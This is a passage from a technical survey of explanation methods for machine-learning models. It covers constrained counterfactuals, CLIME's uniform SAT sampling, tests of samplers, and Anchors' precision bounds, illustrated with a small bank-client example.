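
How the perturbing step works depends on the model:

- For a decision tree, it visits every leaf with the desired class and makes the least change that satisfies the conditions on the path to that leaf. It returns the nearest of these candidates, which is provably optimal for a single tree.
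- For a random forest, each tree proposes its own best change. The algorithm tries every proposal on all the trees and keeps the one that gets the most votes for the desired class.
- For a neural network, it moves each feature a little in the direction of its gradient. The steps must be small because the gradients change quickly from one input to the next.

All three need access to the model's internals. The projecting step depends only on the constraints.

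Projection can undo the effect of perturbation. In one of Deutch and Frost's examples, the input [2, 3, 6] must change to [4, 3, 6] for a tree to give it the desired class. Under the constraint, the first number may not rise by more than the second, so projection moves the input to [3, 4, 6], which no longer has that class. The algorithm then needs a second round, and in general it is not guaranteed to finish.

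The bank model has the same difficulty. Suppose the perturbing step switches A and U to false, and the projecting step allows only whole numbers.

| Input | A | B | U | S | Output | Obeys the bank's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original client | true | true | true | false | yes | yes |
| After switching A and U | false | true | false | false | no | no |
| Repair by restoring A | true | true | false | false | yes | yes |
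| Repair by switching B | false | false | false | false | no | yes |

Both repairs change one feature, so they are equally near the perturbed input, but only the second keeps the new output. If the algorithm restores A, it may loop forever, with each perturbation switching A off and each projection restoring it. The successful repair isn't optimal either. It leaves three features different from the original client's, although switching only A and B also gives an admissible client with the output no. The projection step doesn't find this closer client because it measures distance from the perturbed input rather than the original one.

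For trees, Deutch and Frost avoid the conflict by combining the two steps. For each leaf with the desired class, they put the path's conditions and the user's constraints into a single quadratic program. In the numerical example, this gives [4, 5, 6] in one round. In a tree for the bank model, the only "no" leaf compatible with A = B has both A and B false, so the method finds the optimal change. A forest can use the same method for each tree's proposal, but the vote between proposals still doesn't guarantee an optimal result. For neural networks, Deutch and Frost leave the combined step as an open problem, because gradients show the effect of changing each feature alone, not several together.

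### Explanations of images

Deutch and Frost tested the method on Inception-v3, Google's image recognition network. The network had correctly labelled a photograph as a meerkat with 82% confidence, and the algorithm looked for changes that would lower its confidence below 15%. The explanation highlighted the ten superpixels with the largest changes relative to their size.

Without constraints, the algorithm changed every pixel slightly, and the highlighted areas had little connection with the meerkat. When it could change only 1% of the pixels, most of the highlighted areas were around the meerkat's head and torso. A limit of ten superpixels focused the explanation further.

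Constraints also helped find the causes of errors. A random forest had misclassified a handwritten 4 as a 9. An unconstrained search changed 32 pixels, some of them far from the digit. When the search could only delete pixels, it removed 13, ten of them at the top of the digit. The average over all the 4s the forest misclassified as 9s showed the same pattern, which suggests that a closed top caused the error.

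In another case, Inception-v3 often listed "bee" among its top five labels for photographs of flowers without bees. The explanations highlighted the centres of the flowers, and many of the bee photographs in the training data show a bee on a flower. Deutch and Frost suggest adding photographs of bees without flowers to the training data. Retraining the network on them would directly test whether the original bee photographs caused the error.

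A user study compared four kinds of explanation on 30 images that Inception-v3 had classified correctly. Between 8 and 15 data scientists rated the explanations of each image from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced each one. The pixel limit was 0.1%, stricter than for the meerkat.

| Method | Ratings | Images on which it had the highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-superpixel limit | 4 or 5 for 73% of images | 15 |
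| 0.1% pixel limit | 4 or 5 for 64% of images | 9 |
| LIME | 3 for 56% of images | 5 |
| No constraints | 1 for 44% of images | 1 |

The gap between the constrained and unconstrained versions is good evidence that constraints make these explanations look more sensible to experts. The comparison with LIME is weaker evidence because it used LIME's default settings and only 1,000 perturbations, too few for stable explanations of images. The ratings also don't measure whether an explanation is correct. If the network had recognised an animal by its background, an accurate explanation would highlight the background and might get a low rating.

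### Comparison with optimal changes

Deutch and Frost measured how close the algorithm comes to an optimal change on a problem small enough to solve by brute force. They trained a forest of 50 trees on 1,000 artificial data points with five features and explained 300 points that the forest misclassified. The constraint allowed at most two features to change, and the algorithm ran for up to 30 rounds.

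At a threshold of 85% confidence, the combined version found an answer for 72% of the points, compared with 40% for separate perturbation and projection. When both versions found an answer, the answers matched in all but two cases. The combined version's answers were very close to optimal at high thresholds, where few inputs qualify, and further from optimal at low ones. Its successful runs took fewer than four rounds on average.

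For Inception-v3, no optimal solutions were available. The algorithm reached 95% confidence on only 55% of the 60 images with uncertain predictions under the ten-superpixel limit.

### What the user gains and gives up

The user can control the region of inputs, which LIME's standard sampler does not allow. But the model must be open to inspection, and someone has to write the constraints. The explanation is always built from a minimal change, so a user who wants a weighted sum or a decision tree needs another method. Shrotri and colleagues also call linear inequalities restrictive, which is fair as long as projection has to be fast, because the fast method can't restrict values to whole numbers.

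When the algorithm succeeds, anyone can check directly that the new input satisfies the constraints, and can run the model once to confirm that it reaches the threshold. But the algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change, and if it fails, an admissible change may still exist.

A follow-up paper, *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (Asael, Deutch and colleagues, 2026), offers a richer constraint language. A denial constraint forbids a combination of conditions, such as "A is true and B is false". It can also compare an input with the records in a database. Under one such constraint for New York homes, a property with more bedrooms and more bathrooms than another of the same type can't have a smaller floor area.

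The new language makes projection NP-hard, even without comparisons between records, so Asael and colleagues use a solver. Projection can still undo the change in the model's output. For a Manhattan flat with one bedroom and one bathroom, raising the floor area from 679 to 1,750 square feet moved the predicted price above $1 million. The data included a flat with three bedrooms, two bathrooms and only 704 square feet, so projection cut the area to 704 and the prediction fell back below $1 million. Later rounds found other changes that worked.

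Asael and colleagues compared their method with DiCE, a widely used method that searches for several different counterfactuals at once. Depending on the dataset, between 55.9% and 100% of DiCE's counterfactuals broke at least one constraint, while none from the new method did. Four methods designed to keep counterfactuals plausible, two of them by modelling the data statistically, did no better than DiCE on the Adult census data, where all their valid counterfactuals broke a constraint. These results support stating rules explicitly, but they show only that the new method's counterfactuals satisfy the rules it is given. On a larger census dataset, those rules were a random 200 of the 2,566 that a program had extracted from the data.

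The method took 1.1 to 10.5 times as long as DiCE. On the larger census dataset, a version that rebuilt the solver's constraints for every projection took 18,871 seconds. Reusing them cut this to 301 seconds, after a one-off preparation of 6,168 seconds. The projecting step now works with any model, but these tests used DiCE for the perturbing step, which relied on the neural network's gradients. A fully model-agnostic version would need a different perturbing step.

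### A query algebra for decision trees

*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) also uses linear constraints but gives users much more freedom in how to combine them. It works on decision trees, where each path from the root to a leaf is a list of linear inequalities. The model, the input and the user's background knowledge can therefore all be written as linear constraints.

Users write queries with a small set of operators. Every operator returns a set of linear constraints, so the answer to one query can become part of the next. The table shows how a query finds the nearest counterfactual for the bank's client. The example uses a tree that tests A, then B, and then U if A and B differ.

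| Operator | What it does | Result for the bank's client |
|---|---|---|
| inst | Lists the paths that lead to a chosen class | Three paths to yes for the client and three to no for the counterfactual |
| {U} | Adds the user's constraints | The client's four values, and the bank's two rules for the counterfactual |
| cross | Combines the lists in every possible way | Nine combinations |
| sat | Removes contradictory combinations | One remains, in which the counterfactual has A and B false |
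| inf | Minimises a distance | U stays true and S stays false, so two features change |
| π | Keeps only the chosen features | The counterfactual's values alone |

Another operator, relax, replaces strict inequalities such as x < 3 with slightly tighter non-strict ones, because otherwise a distance may have no exact minimum.

Suppose the bank adds the constraint that the client's contact history can't change. The query then returns an empty answer, because A and B stay true and the output stays yes whatever U and S are. Here the empty answer proves that no such counterfactual exists, whereas a failed perturb-and-project search would not prove it.

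The user can also leave some of the client's values open. If the query fixes only A and B, and the bank's rules apply to the client as well, the query covers all three admissible clients the bank has contacted.

A query can also involve several models. Suppose a tree rejects an applicant when x₁ + x₂ is below 5, and retraining raises the limit to 6. An applicant has x₁ = x₂ = 2 and can't change x₁. Raising x₂ to 3 is enough for the first tree to accept the applicant, but both trees accept only if x₂ is at least 4. State and colleagues' method can find changes that remain valid under both models, provided the user supplies both.

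Yes/no and other whole-number features again make minimisation NP-hard. For each feasible combination of paths, REASONX returns only one optimal assignment of these features. Its answers are correct but may omit others that are equally good.

To explain a model that isn't a decision tree, REASONX needs a surrogate tree, and its proofs then apply to the surrogate. State and colleagues tested this on 100 records from the Adult data, using a tree of depth 3 that agreed with the original model on 92% of held-out records. With race and sex fixed, the nearest counterfactuals were at an average distance of 0.067, compared with 0.53 to 0.73 for DiCE. REASONX took about 0.05 seconds per record, while DiCE took 1.0 to 1.7 seconds. However, REASONX found an answer for only 96% of records, while DiCE found one for all of them. The comparison of distances is also biased towards REASONX, because a change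 that is enough to alter the surrogate's output may not alter the original model's.

REASONX can check for this by drawing random points from the region an answer describes and running the original model on them. But uniform sampling from a region with whole-number features is #P-hard in general, so the tool requires the answer to fix all such features and to limit every other feature to a finite range. The bank's features are all yes/no, so REASONX could check only one client at a time.

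## CLIME: constraints, sampling and fitting as separate parts

CLIME draws only perturbations that already satisfy the user's constraints. Deutch and Frost's method instead perturbs an input and then repairs it to satisfy them, and the repair can undo the change in the model's output. CLIME is model-agnostic, and Shrotri and colleagues believe it was the first such method to accept constraints. The main difficulty is sampling, since admissible inputs can be rare and a sampler may draw some of them more often than others.

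### How the parts fit together

CLIME has four steps:

1. The user writes the constraints as a Boolean formula, which combines yes/no features with "and", "or" and "not".
2. A sampler draws solutions of the formula. Each solution is a perturbation.
3. CLIME translates each perturbation into the form the model receives, runs the model and records the output.
4. It fits a weighted sum of a few features to the outputs, as LIME does.

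A separate procedure then estimates the surrogate's fidelity.

| Part | Guarantee | Possible replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | None: the user has to get it right | Any formula over the same features |
| Sampler | Every perturbation satisfies the formula, and all solutions are equally or almost equally likely | Any sampler, though some have no proof |
| Model | None | Any classifier that returns outputs |
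| Surrogate | None | A decision tree or another simple model |
| Fidelity estimate | The estimate is within a chosen margin, with a chosen probability | Any method that works on the same samples |

The margin of error for fidelity is valid when the sampler is uniform or almost uniform, so switching to one that has not been proven to be either removes the guarantees for both the sampling and the fidelity estimate.

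Shrotri and colleagues suggest trying a decision tree when a weighted sum has low fidelity, but they tested only weighted sums. They also suggest extending CLIME to Shapley values, for which a constrained sampler could supply the conditional value function.

### Boolean constraints

The bank's two rules form the formula

(A ↔ B) ∧ (S → U)

where ↔ means "if and only if", ∧ means "and" and → means "implies". Boolean formulas can express any condition on yes/no features.

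Users can also write constraints that keep perturbations close to the explained input. For example, a formula can require that at least k words of a text remain, or that at least k superpixels of an image stay visible. This is useful because a uniform sampler draws every input with the same probability, however far it is from the original. With 40 yes/no features and no constraints, a perturbation changes 20 of them on average, and only 821 of the roughly one trillion possible inputs differ from the original in two features or fewer.

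A region can also be too small to be informative. Suppose the bank requires at least three of the client's four values to stay the same. Together with the two rules, this leaves three inputs: the original client, the same client married, and the same client as a student. The model outputs yes for all three, so a surrogate that always outputs yes has a fidelity of 1 but gives the user no information about the features.

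### CLIME on the bank model

Over all six admissible inputs, the model's output equals both A and B. With true and yes coded as +1 and false and no as −1, the surrogate

g = w₁A + w₂B, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

matches the model exactly. U and S get a weight of zero. LIME's best weighted sum gave U a weight of 1/2 and was off by 0.5 on every input, so the constraints have improved the fit and removed the weight that came from impossible clients.

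But the data do not determine w₁ and w₂ separately. Weights of 1/2 and 1/2 fit perfectly, as do 1 and 0, or 3 and −2. More samples would not help, because A and B agree in every admissible input.

Regression software often settles such ties by penalising large weights. A penalty on squared weights is smallest when the split is even. Lasso penalises absolute values, so its penalty is the same for every split into two non-negative weights. If the user asks for only one feature, the software's tie-breaking rule determines whether A or B is reported. Someone who sees a weight of 1 for A and none for B could wrongly conclude that the model ignores B. Reporting a single weight for the pair would avoid this.

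### Why admissible inputs are hard to sample

The simplest sampler draws all features at random and rejects any input that breaks a constraint. For the bank's rules, it accepts 6 of 16 draws on average. With ten independent copies of the four features and their rules, the acceptance rate falls to (6/16)¹⁰, or about 1 in 18,000. Collecting the 5,000 perturbations that LIME uses by default would take about 91 million draws. With 20 copies, the sampler would accept about one draw in 330 million.

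A SAT solver, which searches for solutions to Boolean formulas, finds admissible inputs much faster. But it stops at the first solution, and repeated runs aren't guaranteed to cover the solutions evenly. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2014) note in *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator* that starting such solvers from random seeds can give a highly skewed distribution of solutions.

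Random choices within the solver do not solve the problem. A sampler called CMSGen repeatedly picks a random feature, gives it a random value and fills in whatever the constraints then imply. Consider how this works for the rule "S implies U". If the sampler picks S first and makes it true, U must be true. If it picks U first and makes it false, S must be false. The resulting probabilities are uneven:

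| U | S | Uniform sampler | Random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| true | true | 1/3 | 3/8 |
| false | false | 1/3 | 3/8 |

The bank's client is unmarried and not a student, a combination that this procedure draws too rarely. The imbalance grows with the number of constraints. With ten copies, the most likely solutions are (3/2)¹⁰ ≈ 58 times as likely as the least likely one.

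### WAPS: compile the formula and count

When the user wants exact uniformity, CLIME can use the sampler from *WAPS*, by Gupta, Sharma and colleagues. The sampler, also called WAPS, works on a compiled form of the formula called d-DNNF (deterministic decomposable negation normal form). A d-DNNF is a network of "and" and "or" nodes that makes solutions easy to count. The branches of an "and" node share no features, so their solution counts are multiplied, while the branches of an "or" node share no solutions, so their counts are added.

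To build this structure, the compiler picks a feature and processes the formula once with that feature true and once with it false. In each case, it fills in any values that follow and splits what remains into parts that share no features. It then repeats the process on each part, storing results to reuse when the same part comes up again. For the bank, the structure has three main nodes.

| Node | Condition | Solutions |
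|---|---|---|
| First "or" | A and B are both true, or both false | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Second "or" | U is true and S is either, or both are false | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| "And" | Both conditions hold | 2 × 3 = 6 |

WAPS starts sampling at the top node. At an "and" node, it makes a choice in each branch. At an "or" node, it picks one branch, with probability proportional to that branch's number of solutions. In the bank example, it makes A and B both true or both false with equal probability. It then makes U true with probability 2/3 and, if U is true, picks each value of S with probability 1/2. Each of the six clients therefore has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 of being drawn.

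Ten copies of the bank's rules have about 60 million solutions, but the compiled structure is only about ten times as large as the one for a single copy. Drawing a sample from it takes time proportional to its size and avoids the 18,000 rejected draws.

Compiling can take much longer than sampling. *Pseudo-Boolean d-DNNF Compilation for Expressive Feature Modeling Constructs* (2025) notes that counting solutions takes linear time on a d-DNNF. Counting them for a general formula is #P-hard, so compiling some formulas must be slow or produce a very large d-DNNF. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, WAPS sampled from 588 of 773 benchmark formulas within 1,800 seconds each, compared with 24 for an earlier sampler, WeightGen. Asking for more samples barely changed the running time, because WAPS compiles each formula only once.

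If a user narrows the region only by fixing the values of some features, the same structure is still a d-DNNF, as *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (2026) explains. A bank employee interested only in clients with A false can therefore keep the compiled formula and ignore the branch where A is true, which leaves three solutions. A constraint that links several features may require a new compilation.

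That framework also offers a way to make sampling reproducible. The method counts the solutions, draws a random number between one and the total, and retrieves the solution in that position. A user who keeps the same random seed gets the same perturbations and can repeat an explanation exactly.

### UniGen3: divide the solutions into small cells

Some formulas are too hard to compile. UniGen3 (Soos, Gocht and Meel, *Tinted, Detached, and Lazy CNF-XOR solving*) avoids compilation by using parity constraints to divide the solutions at random into small groups called cells. Each constraint picks a random subset of the features, half of them on average, and requires either an even or an odd number of that subset to be true. About half of the solutions satisfy each constraint.

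The method works as follows:

1. If the formula has few solutions, the sampler lists them all and picks one at random. The bank's six solutions fall into this case, so the result is exactly uniform.
2. Otherwise, it estimates the number of solutions and works out roughly how many parity constraints will leave a small cell.
3. It adds that many random parity constraints to the formula and asks a SAT solver to list every solution in the cell.
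4. If the cell is too large or too small, it tries a slightly different number of constraints.
5. It picks a solution at random from an acceptable cell, or reports failure if it finds none.

With ten copies of the bank's rules, 21 parity constraints would leave an average of about 29 of the 60 million solutions in each cell. Each solution is equally likely to fall into the chosen cell, but its chance of being picked from that cell depends on how many others are in it. The limits on cell size bound this variation.

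### The almost-uniform guarantee and its cost

For the original UniGen, Chakraborty and colleagues proved that, for a formula with M solutions, each solution's probability lies between

1/[(1 + ε)(M − 1)] and (1 + ε)/(M − 1)

where ε is the tolerance. The sampler returns a solution with probability at least 0.62. In tests with 1,000 draws per formula, it succeeded at least 98% of the time.

A smaller ε requires larger cells and therefore more work for the solver. The original algorithm's formulas allow up to about 50 solutions per cell when ε is 16 and up to about 1,100 when ε is 2. The proof requires ε to be above 1.71, and the limit on cell size grows without bound as ε approaches that value.

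For CLIME, Shrotri and colleagues recommend WAPS when ε is zero and say that an almost-uniform sampler such as UniGen3 is enough otherwise. But the original proof does not cover a tolerance as small as 0.2. A user who needs a guarantee that tight should use an exact sampler or a formula with few enough solutions to list.

Soos and colleagues ran UniGen3 with ε = 16, which allows each solution's probability to differ from the uniform value by a factor of up to about 17, but the samples were much more even in practice. The researchers drew about four million samples from a formula with 16,384 solutions and compared them with the same number from a perfectly uniform sampler. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, was 0.0040, which is about what chance alone would produce between two perfectly uniform samplers.

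Such samplers spend over 99% of their running time in the SAT solver. UniGen3 drew 500 samples within 5,000 seconds for 1,063 of 1,896 benchmark formulas. The number of variables predicted a formula's difficulty poorly. One formula with 395,951 variables took 924 seconds, while another with only 849 exceeded the 5,000-second limit.

Part of the reason is that parity constraints need only involve variables from a set whose values determine all the others, which Chakraborty and colleagues call an independent support. For the bank, A, U and S are enough because B always equals A. One of their benchmarks had 486,193 variables but an independent support of only 31, so an average parity constraint contained 16 variables instead of about 243,000. This helps most when a formula contains many auxiliary variables, and less when it covers hundreds of features that can vary almost independently.

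### Tests of the samplers

A sampling algorithm may be proven uniform, but a program that implements it may contain bugs or depart from the algorithm. *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues, 2025) reports five statistical tests of seven samplers, using up to 195 formulas. One test checks how often each feature is true. For the bank, a uniform sampler should make U true in 2/3 of its samples and S true in 1/3, whereas CMSGen's random choices would give 5/8 and 3/8. The table shows four of the samplers.

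| Sampler | Method | Proof for the algorithm | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniGen3 | Parity constraints | Almost uniform | 5 of 5 |
| KUS | d-DNNF | Uniform | 2 of 5 |
| SPUR | Exact counting | Uniform | 1 of 5 |
| CMSGen | Random choices in a solver | None | 0 of 5 |

The sampler with the weaker theoretical guarantee therefore did better than two with exact guarantees. KUS is the predecessor of WAPS and draws samples in almost the same way. Zeyen and colleagues did not test WAPS, so its implementation needs testing before anyone relies on it for exact uniformity.

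The result for UniGen3 has two limits. Zeyen and colleagues kept only formulas from which UniGen3 could draw 1,000 samples within ten minutes, and passing a uniformity test does not prove that a sampler is uniform. The most direct test counts how often each solution appears, and needs at least five samples per solution to be reliable. For ten copies of the bank's rules, it would need about 300 million.

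Acceptance by Barbarik, an earlier tester, is fairly weak evidence on its own that a sampler is uniform. Barbarik compares a sampler with a reference sampler that is supposed to be uniform, but SPUR, which has served as that reference, failed four of the five newer tests. CMSGen's developers used Barbarik to tune it, and Barbarik accepts CMSGen even though it failed all five.

### Faster samplers

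Much recent work aims for speed. *SAT Sampling at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation* (Nadel, Shalmon and Strichman, 2026) presents GPAP-S, which runs thousands of attempts to find a solution at once on a graphics processor. In each attempt, it sets some variables, fills in any values they force, and continues until it has a full solution. If it reaches a contradiction, it abandons the attempt instead of backtracking. On 41 circuits, GPAP-S was between 83 and 1,571 times as fast as CMSGen, depending on the set of tests.

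GPAP-S returns only valid solutions, but it has not been proven to sample them uniformly. As evidence of its quality, Nadel and colleagues report that Barbarik accepted it on every circuit they tested. *High-Throughput SAT Sampling* (Ardakani, Kang and colleagues, 2025) also uses graphics processors, but it turns the formula into a continuous function and uses gradients to search for varied solutions. According to Nadel and colleagues, samplers of this kind become far slower when valid solutions are rare, which is also when rejection sampling fails.

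These gains in sampling speed may be of little use to CLIME. An explanation needs a few thousand perturbations, and the model has to run on each of them. If running the model takes most of the time, a faster sampler saves little time overall, and the user loses the guarantee.

Theoretical progress has been narrower. *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026) gives an almost-uniform sampler for random formulas in which every condition involves the same large number of variables, k. Its expected running time is only slightly worse than quadratic in the total number of variables, with an exponent of at most 2.06 when k = 20. The result doesn't cover the rules that people write about their data, which are not random and often involve only two or three features, like the bank's.

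### The bank experiment

Shrotri and colleagues tested CLIME on the real data behind the bank example. They took four integrity constraints from Deutch and Frost:

- A client has never been contacted if and only if the time since the last contact is undefined.
- A client has never been contacted if and only if the outcome of the previous contact is unknown.
- A student is unmarried and younger than 35.
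- A client with an administrative job has a secondary education.

The CLIME evaluation used ten random forests, trained with different random seeds and averaging 90% accuracy. The task was to explain why a client whom the bank had never contacted did not open a deposit. Fidelity was averaged over explanations of 100 inputs for each forest.

| Constraints | Average fidelity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
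| The four integrity constraints | 0.89 |
| The same four, and "never contacted" | 0.98 |

The integrity constraints hardly changed average fidelity, which was 0.90 without them and 0.89 with them. But Shrotri and colleagues define fidelity over the inputs that satisfy the constraints in use, so the 0.90 includes impossible clients. The similar scores therefore do not show that the two explanations are equally good for real clients.

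The rise to 0.98 shows that a weighted sum imitates the forests well for clients without earlier contact, but not how much the forests' output varies among those clients. In the small bank model, the same restriction leaves three clients. The model outputs "no" for all of them, so a surrogate that always predicts "no" has a fidelity of 1. Comparing the surrogate with a constant prediction, as Burger's skill score does, would show how much the features contribute to its fidelity.

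The most frequent features in the explanations also changed:

- Without constraints, they were the number of previous contacts, the time since the last contact, the duration of the latest call, the outcome of the previous contact, and whether the client had a housing loan.
- With all the constraints, they were age, type of contact, the duration of the latest call, whether the client had a personal loan, and month.

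Three of the five features in the first list have the same value for every client without earlier contact, so they cannot explain differences within that group or improve the fit. CLIME never chose them once the constraints were in place, which is a useful but predictable check on the software.

Which list is better depends on the question. The first compares clients with no earlier contact to all other clients, so the lack of contact may matter. The second compares clients with no earlier contact only to one another. The constraints let the user choose which comparison to make.

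The first two integrity constraints also create the same problem as with A and B. For a client without earlier contact, "no previous contacts", "time undefined" and "outcome unknown" agree in every admissible perturbation, so a surrogate can give all the weight to any one of them. In one of Shrotri and colleagues' examples, adding the integrity constraints removed the number of contacts and the previous outcome from the top five but kept the time since the last contact. This does not show that the model relies more on time than on the other two.

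### The census experiment

The second experiment used the Adult census data, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Shrotri and colleagues trained ten forests of 20 trees, with an average accuracy of 83%, and again averaged fidelity over 100 inputs. Fidelity was 0.68 for men without a college degree. It rose to 0.98 when the researchers also required capital gain and capital loss to be "unknown".

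The low score was useful because it gave the user a reason not to trust the first explanation. But the second explanation no longer covers men with a known capital gain, for whom a weighted sum may still be a poor summary. Repeatedly narrowing the region until fidelity is high can exclude the cases that most need explaining.

The sampling distribution may account for part of the difference. If capital gain and loss can each be unknown, low or high, there are nine combinations, and a sampler that draws each combination equally often will have both unknown in only a ninth of its samples. Most people have no capital gains or losses. If "unknown" includes these people, the score of 0.68 mostly reflects combinations that are rare in the population, and the score of 0.98 is closer to what a typical person would get.

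In a further experiment on a dataset about reoffending, constrained sampling exposed a classifier's reliance on race that LIME's heuristic sampling had missed.

### Continuous features

CLIME's formulas apply only to yes/no features, so continuous features have to be divided into ranges. This limits the constraints a user can state exactly. For example, the rule that students are younger than 35 can be stated exactly only if one of the age ranges ends at 35. If the software instead uses a range from 30 to 40, the formula must either allow some students who break the rule or exclude some who obey it.

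Translating the yes/no features back into numbers adds another source of error. Many ages fall in the same range, and CLIME picks one at random, as LIME does. If the model's output differs across those ages, uniform sampling of the yes/no features cannot remove the resulting disagreement between the model and the surrogate.

Shrotri and colleagues hope to use richer constraint languages once samplers for them improve. In *CSB*, Shaw and Meel move towards this with a tool that counts and samples solutions of constraints on bit-vectors, which are binary numbers of fixed length. These constraints can directly express rules about whole numbers, such as "age is below 35", but not about arbitrary real numbers.

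### Where the constraints come from

The usefulness of the sampler's guarantee depends on how well the user's formula separates possible clients from impossible ones. Two of the four bank rules exclude people who could easily exist, such as a 36-year-old student or an administrator with a university degree. If such a person becomes a client, CLIME's perturbations will not include anyone similar. If a rule is missing, the perturbations can include impossible clients.

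Marques-Silva notes that in most cases nobody knows the constraints in advance. Software can learn them from training data, and he reports that this shortens sufficient reasons. Shrotri and colleagues also suggest learning constraints to help users define regions. To keep the search manageable, Cooper and Amgoud propose restricting it to rules that involve only a few features.

However, a learned rule may hold only by chance. If 2% of clients are married students, a sample of 100 clients has a 13% chance of containing none. A program could then learn the false rule that students are never married, and the sampler would generate no married students.

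### Uniform sampling and real populations

A uniform sampler draws every admissible input with equal probability, but some inputs are more common than others in real populations. In the bank example, two of the six admissible clients are students, so a third of the perturbations describe students. Suppose that only 2% of the bank's actual clients are students, and that a surrogate is wrong for all students and right for everyone else. Its fidelity would be 0.67 over uniform samples but 0.98 over the bank's clients.

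The proportions also depend on how the user codes the features. Suppose the bank replaced "unmarried" with four yes/no features for married, single, divorced and widowed, exactly one of which must be true. The number of admissible inputs would rise from six to 14. The share of students in the samples would rise from 1/3 to 3/7, and the share of married people would fall from 1/3 to 1/7. The surrogate and its fidelity could therefore change even though the model, the rules and the clients stayed the same.

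Weighted sampling can correct this. WAPS lets the user assign a weight to each value of a feature, and draws each solution with probability proportional to the product of its weights. The proportions in the samples can differ from these weights. If "student" has a weight of 0.1 and "not a student" has 0.9, only 5.3% of the bank's samples are students, because the constraints also exclude married students. The user may therefore have to adjust the weights several times. *INC* (Yang, Liang and Meel, 2023) presents a sampler designed for repeated changes to the weights.

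Shrotri and colleagues say weighted sampling would be easy to add to CLIME. In principle, weighted formulas can represent a large family of distributions, including ones where features depend on each other. But the user needs data to choose realistic weights, and the sampler's proof covers only the distribution those weights define.

### Later methods with constraints

REASONX, a later method introduced in *Declarative Reasoning on Explanations Using Constraint Logic Programming* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2023), keeps CLIME's user-supplied constraints but handles continuous features without dividing them into ranges.

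Cooper and Amgoud's sample-based reasons are closer to CLIME, and a constrained sampler could supply the sample when no dataset is available. With uniform sampling, one could also estimate how often the reasons fail on inputs outside the sample.

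## Measuring fidelity with a stated margin of error

A fidelity score estimated from a sample can be wrong by chance. A surrogate that agrees with the model on 70% of a region has a 15% chance of agreeing on at least nine of ten sampled inputs. Users therefore need to know how far a score may be from the true value and which inputs that value covers.

### Anchors: rules with an estimated precision

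Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, made sampling error part of the search for an explanation. An anchor is an if-then rule, such as "if A and B are true, the output is yes". Two numbers describe it:

precision = the probability that an input matching the rule gets the same output as the explained input

coverage = the probability that an input matches the rule

Both depend on the perturbation distribution D from which the method draws inputs. Precision is one minus the relevance error. Anchors searches for the rule with the widest coverage among those whose precision is at least τ with probability at least 1 − δ. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05.

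The number of possible rules doubles with each feature, so the search builds them one condition at a time:

1. Start with the empty rule, which matches every input.
2. Extend each current rule by one condition that the explained input meets.
3. Sample inputs that match the extended rules, and keep the ten rules that appear most precise.
4. Accept any of these whose lower confidence bound exceeds 0.95, and remember the accepted rule with the widest coverage.
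5. Repeat from step 2, dropping rules that cover no more than the best accepted one, until none remain.

Most queries go into step 3. Giving every rule the same number of samples would waste many samples on clearly poor rules, so Anchors uses KL-LUCB, an algorithm for finding the best of several options with few trials. To find a single best rule, it repeatedly picks the rule with the highest estimated precision and, from the rest, the rule with the highest upper confidence bound, then draws one more sample for each. It stops when the second rule's upper bound exceeds the first's lower bound by no more than 0.1. The version that keeps ten rules works similarly.

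For the bank's client, suppose all 16 inputs are equally likely. "A is true", "B is true" and "U is true" each have a precision of 0.75, and "S is false" has 0.5, so no single condition qualifies. In the second round, the pairs A with B, A with U, and B with U each have a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.25. The search returns one of these three pairs, which are also the client's sufficient reasons.

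The evidence is statistical, however. A rule with precision below 0.95 would have less than a 5% chance of producing 59 agreements in a row. A single test of a perfect rule therefore needs 59 queries, but up to 5% of matching inputs could still be exceptions. Anchors needs more queries because it checks its bounds repeatedly as samples arrive.

Ribeiro and colleagues took from a few seconds to a few minutes to generate their explanations. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing and adapting earlier rules. In *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, Koriche (2024) replaces the search with constraint programming and reports better results than Anchors.

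### What the confidence bounds cover

The bounds apply only to the distribution D. For tabular data, Anchors keeps the values named in the rule and copies the rest from a random row of a validation dataset. This can create impossible clients, because the copied values may not fit the fixed ones. If the validation data contain each of the six admissible clients equally often, the rule "A is true" has three different precisions, depending on how the inputs are drawn.

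| Source of the inputs | Precision of "A is true" |
|---|---|
| All 16 inputs, equally likely | 0.75 |
| A set to true, with B, U and S copied from a random admissible client | 0.83 |
| A random admissible client with A true | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.8, Anchors would accept this rule, but someone who counted all 16 inputs equally would reject it. Drawing more samples would make each estimate more accurate but would not bring the two estimates closer together.

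Copying from real rows does help the rules apply to real data. Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on held-out records from three datasets, with three kinds of model. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7% and fell below 95% in only two of the nine combinations. LIME's weighted sums, applied to the same records regardless of their distance from the explained input, were right 65.7% to 81.0% of the time. But anchors covered only 1.1% to 28.6% of the records on average.

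People also seem to understand where an anchor applies. In a study of 26 students, those shown one anchor for the Adult census data predicted the model's output for 43% of new people and were always right. Those shown one LIME explanation made predictions for 89% and were right 68% of the time. After a second explanation, the two groups were about equally accurate. On a dataset about reoffending, the groups were about equally accurate after one explanation, but after two, students shown anchors were right 96% of the time and those shown LIME explanations 73%.

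Other distributions give less favourable results. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) applied Anchors to images of handwritten 3s and 5s and used a statistical model of the data to fill in the pixels that the explanations left free. The chance that the output stayed the same was far below Anchors' target of 0.95.

The bounds also don't guarantee that the search has found the rule with the widest coverage. Repeated runs may return different rules, so *A Sea of Words* (2022) ran Anchors ten times on each document in its tests on neural networks. Near a decision boundary, the only precise rules may be very long. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a person with a predicted probability of high income of 0.57, whose anchor needed nine conditions.

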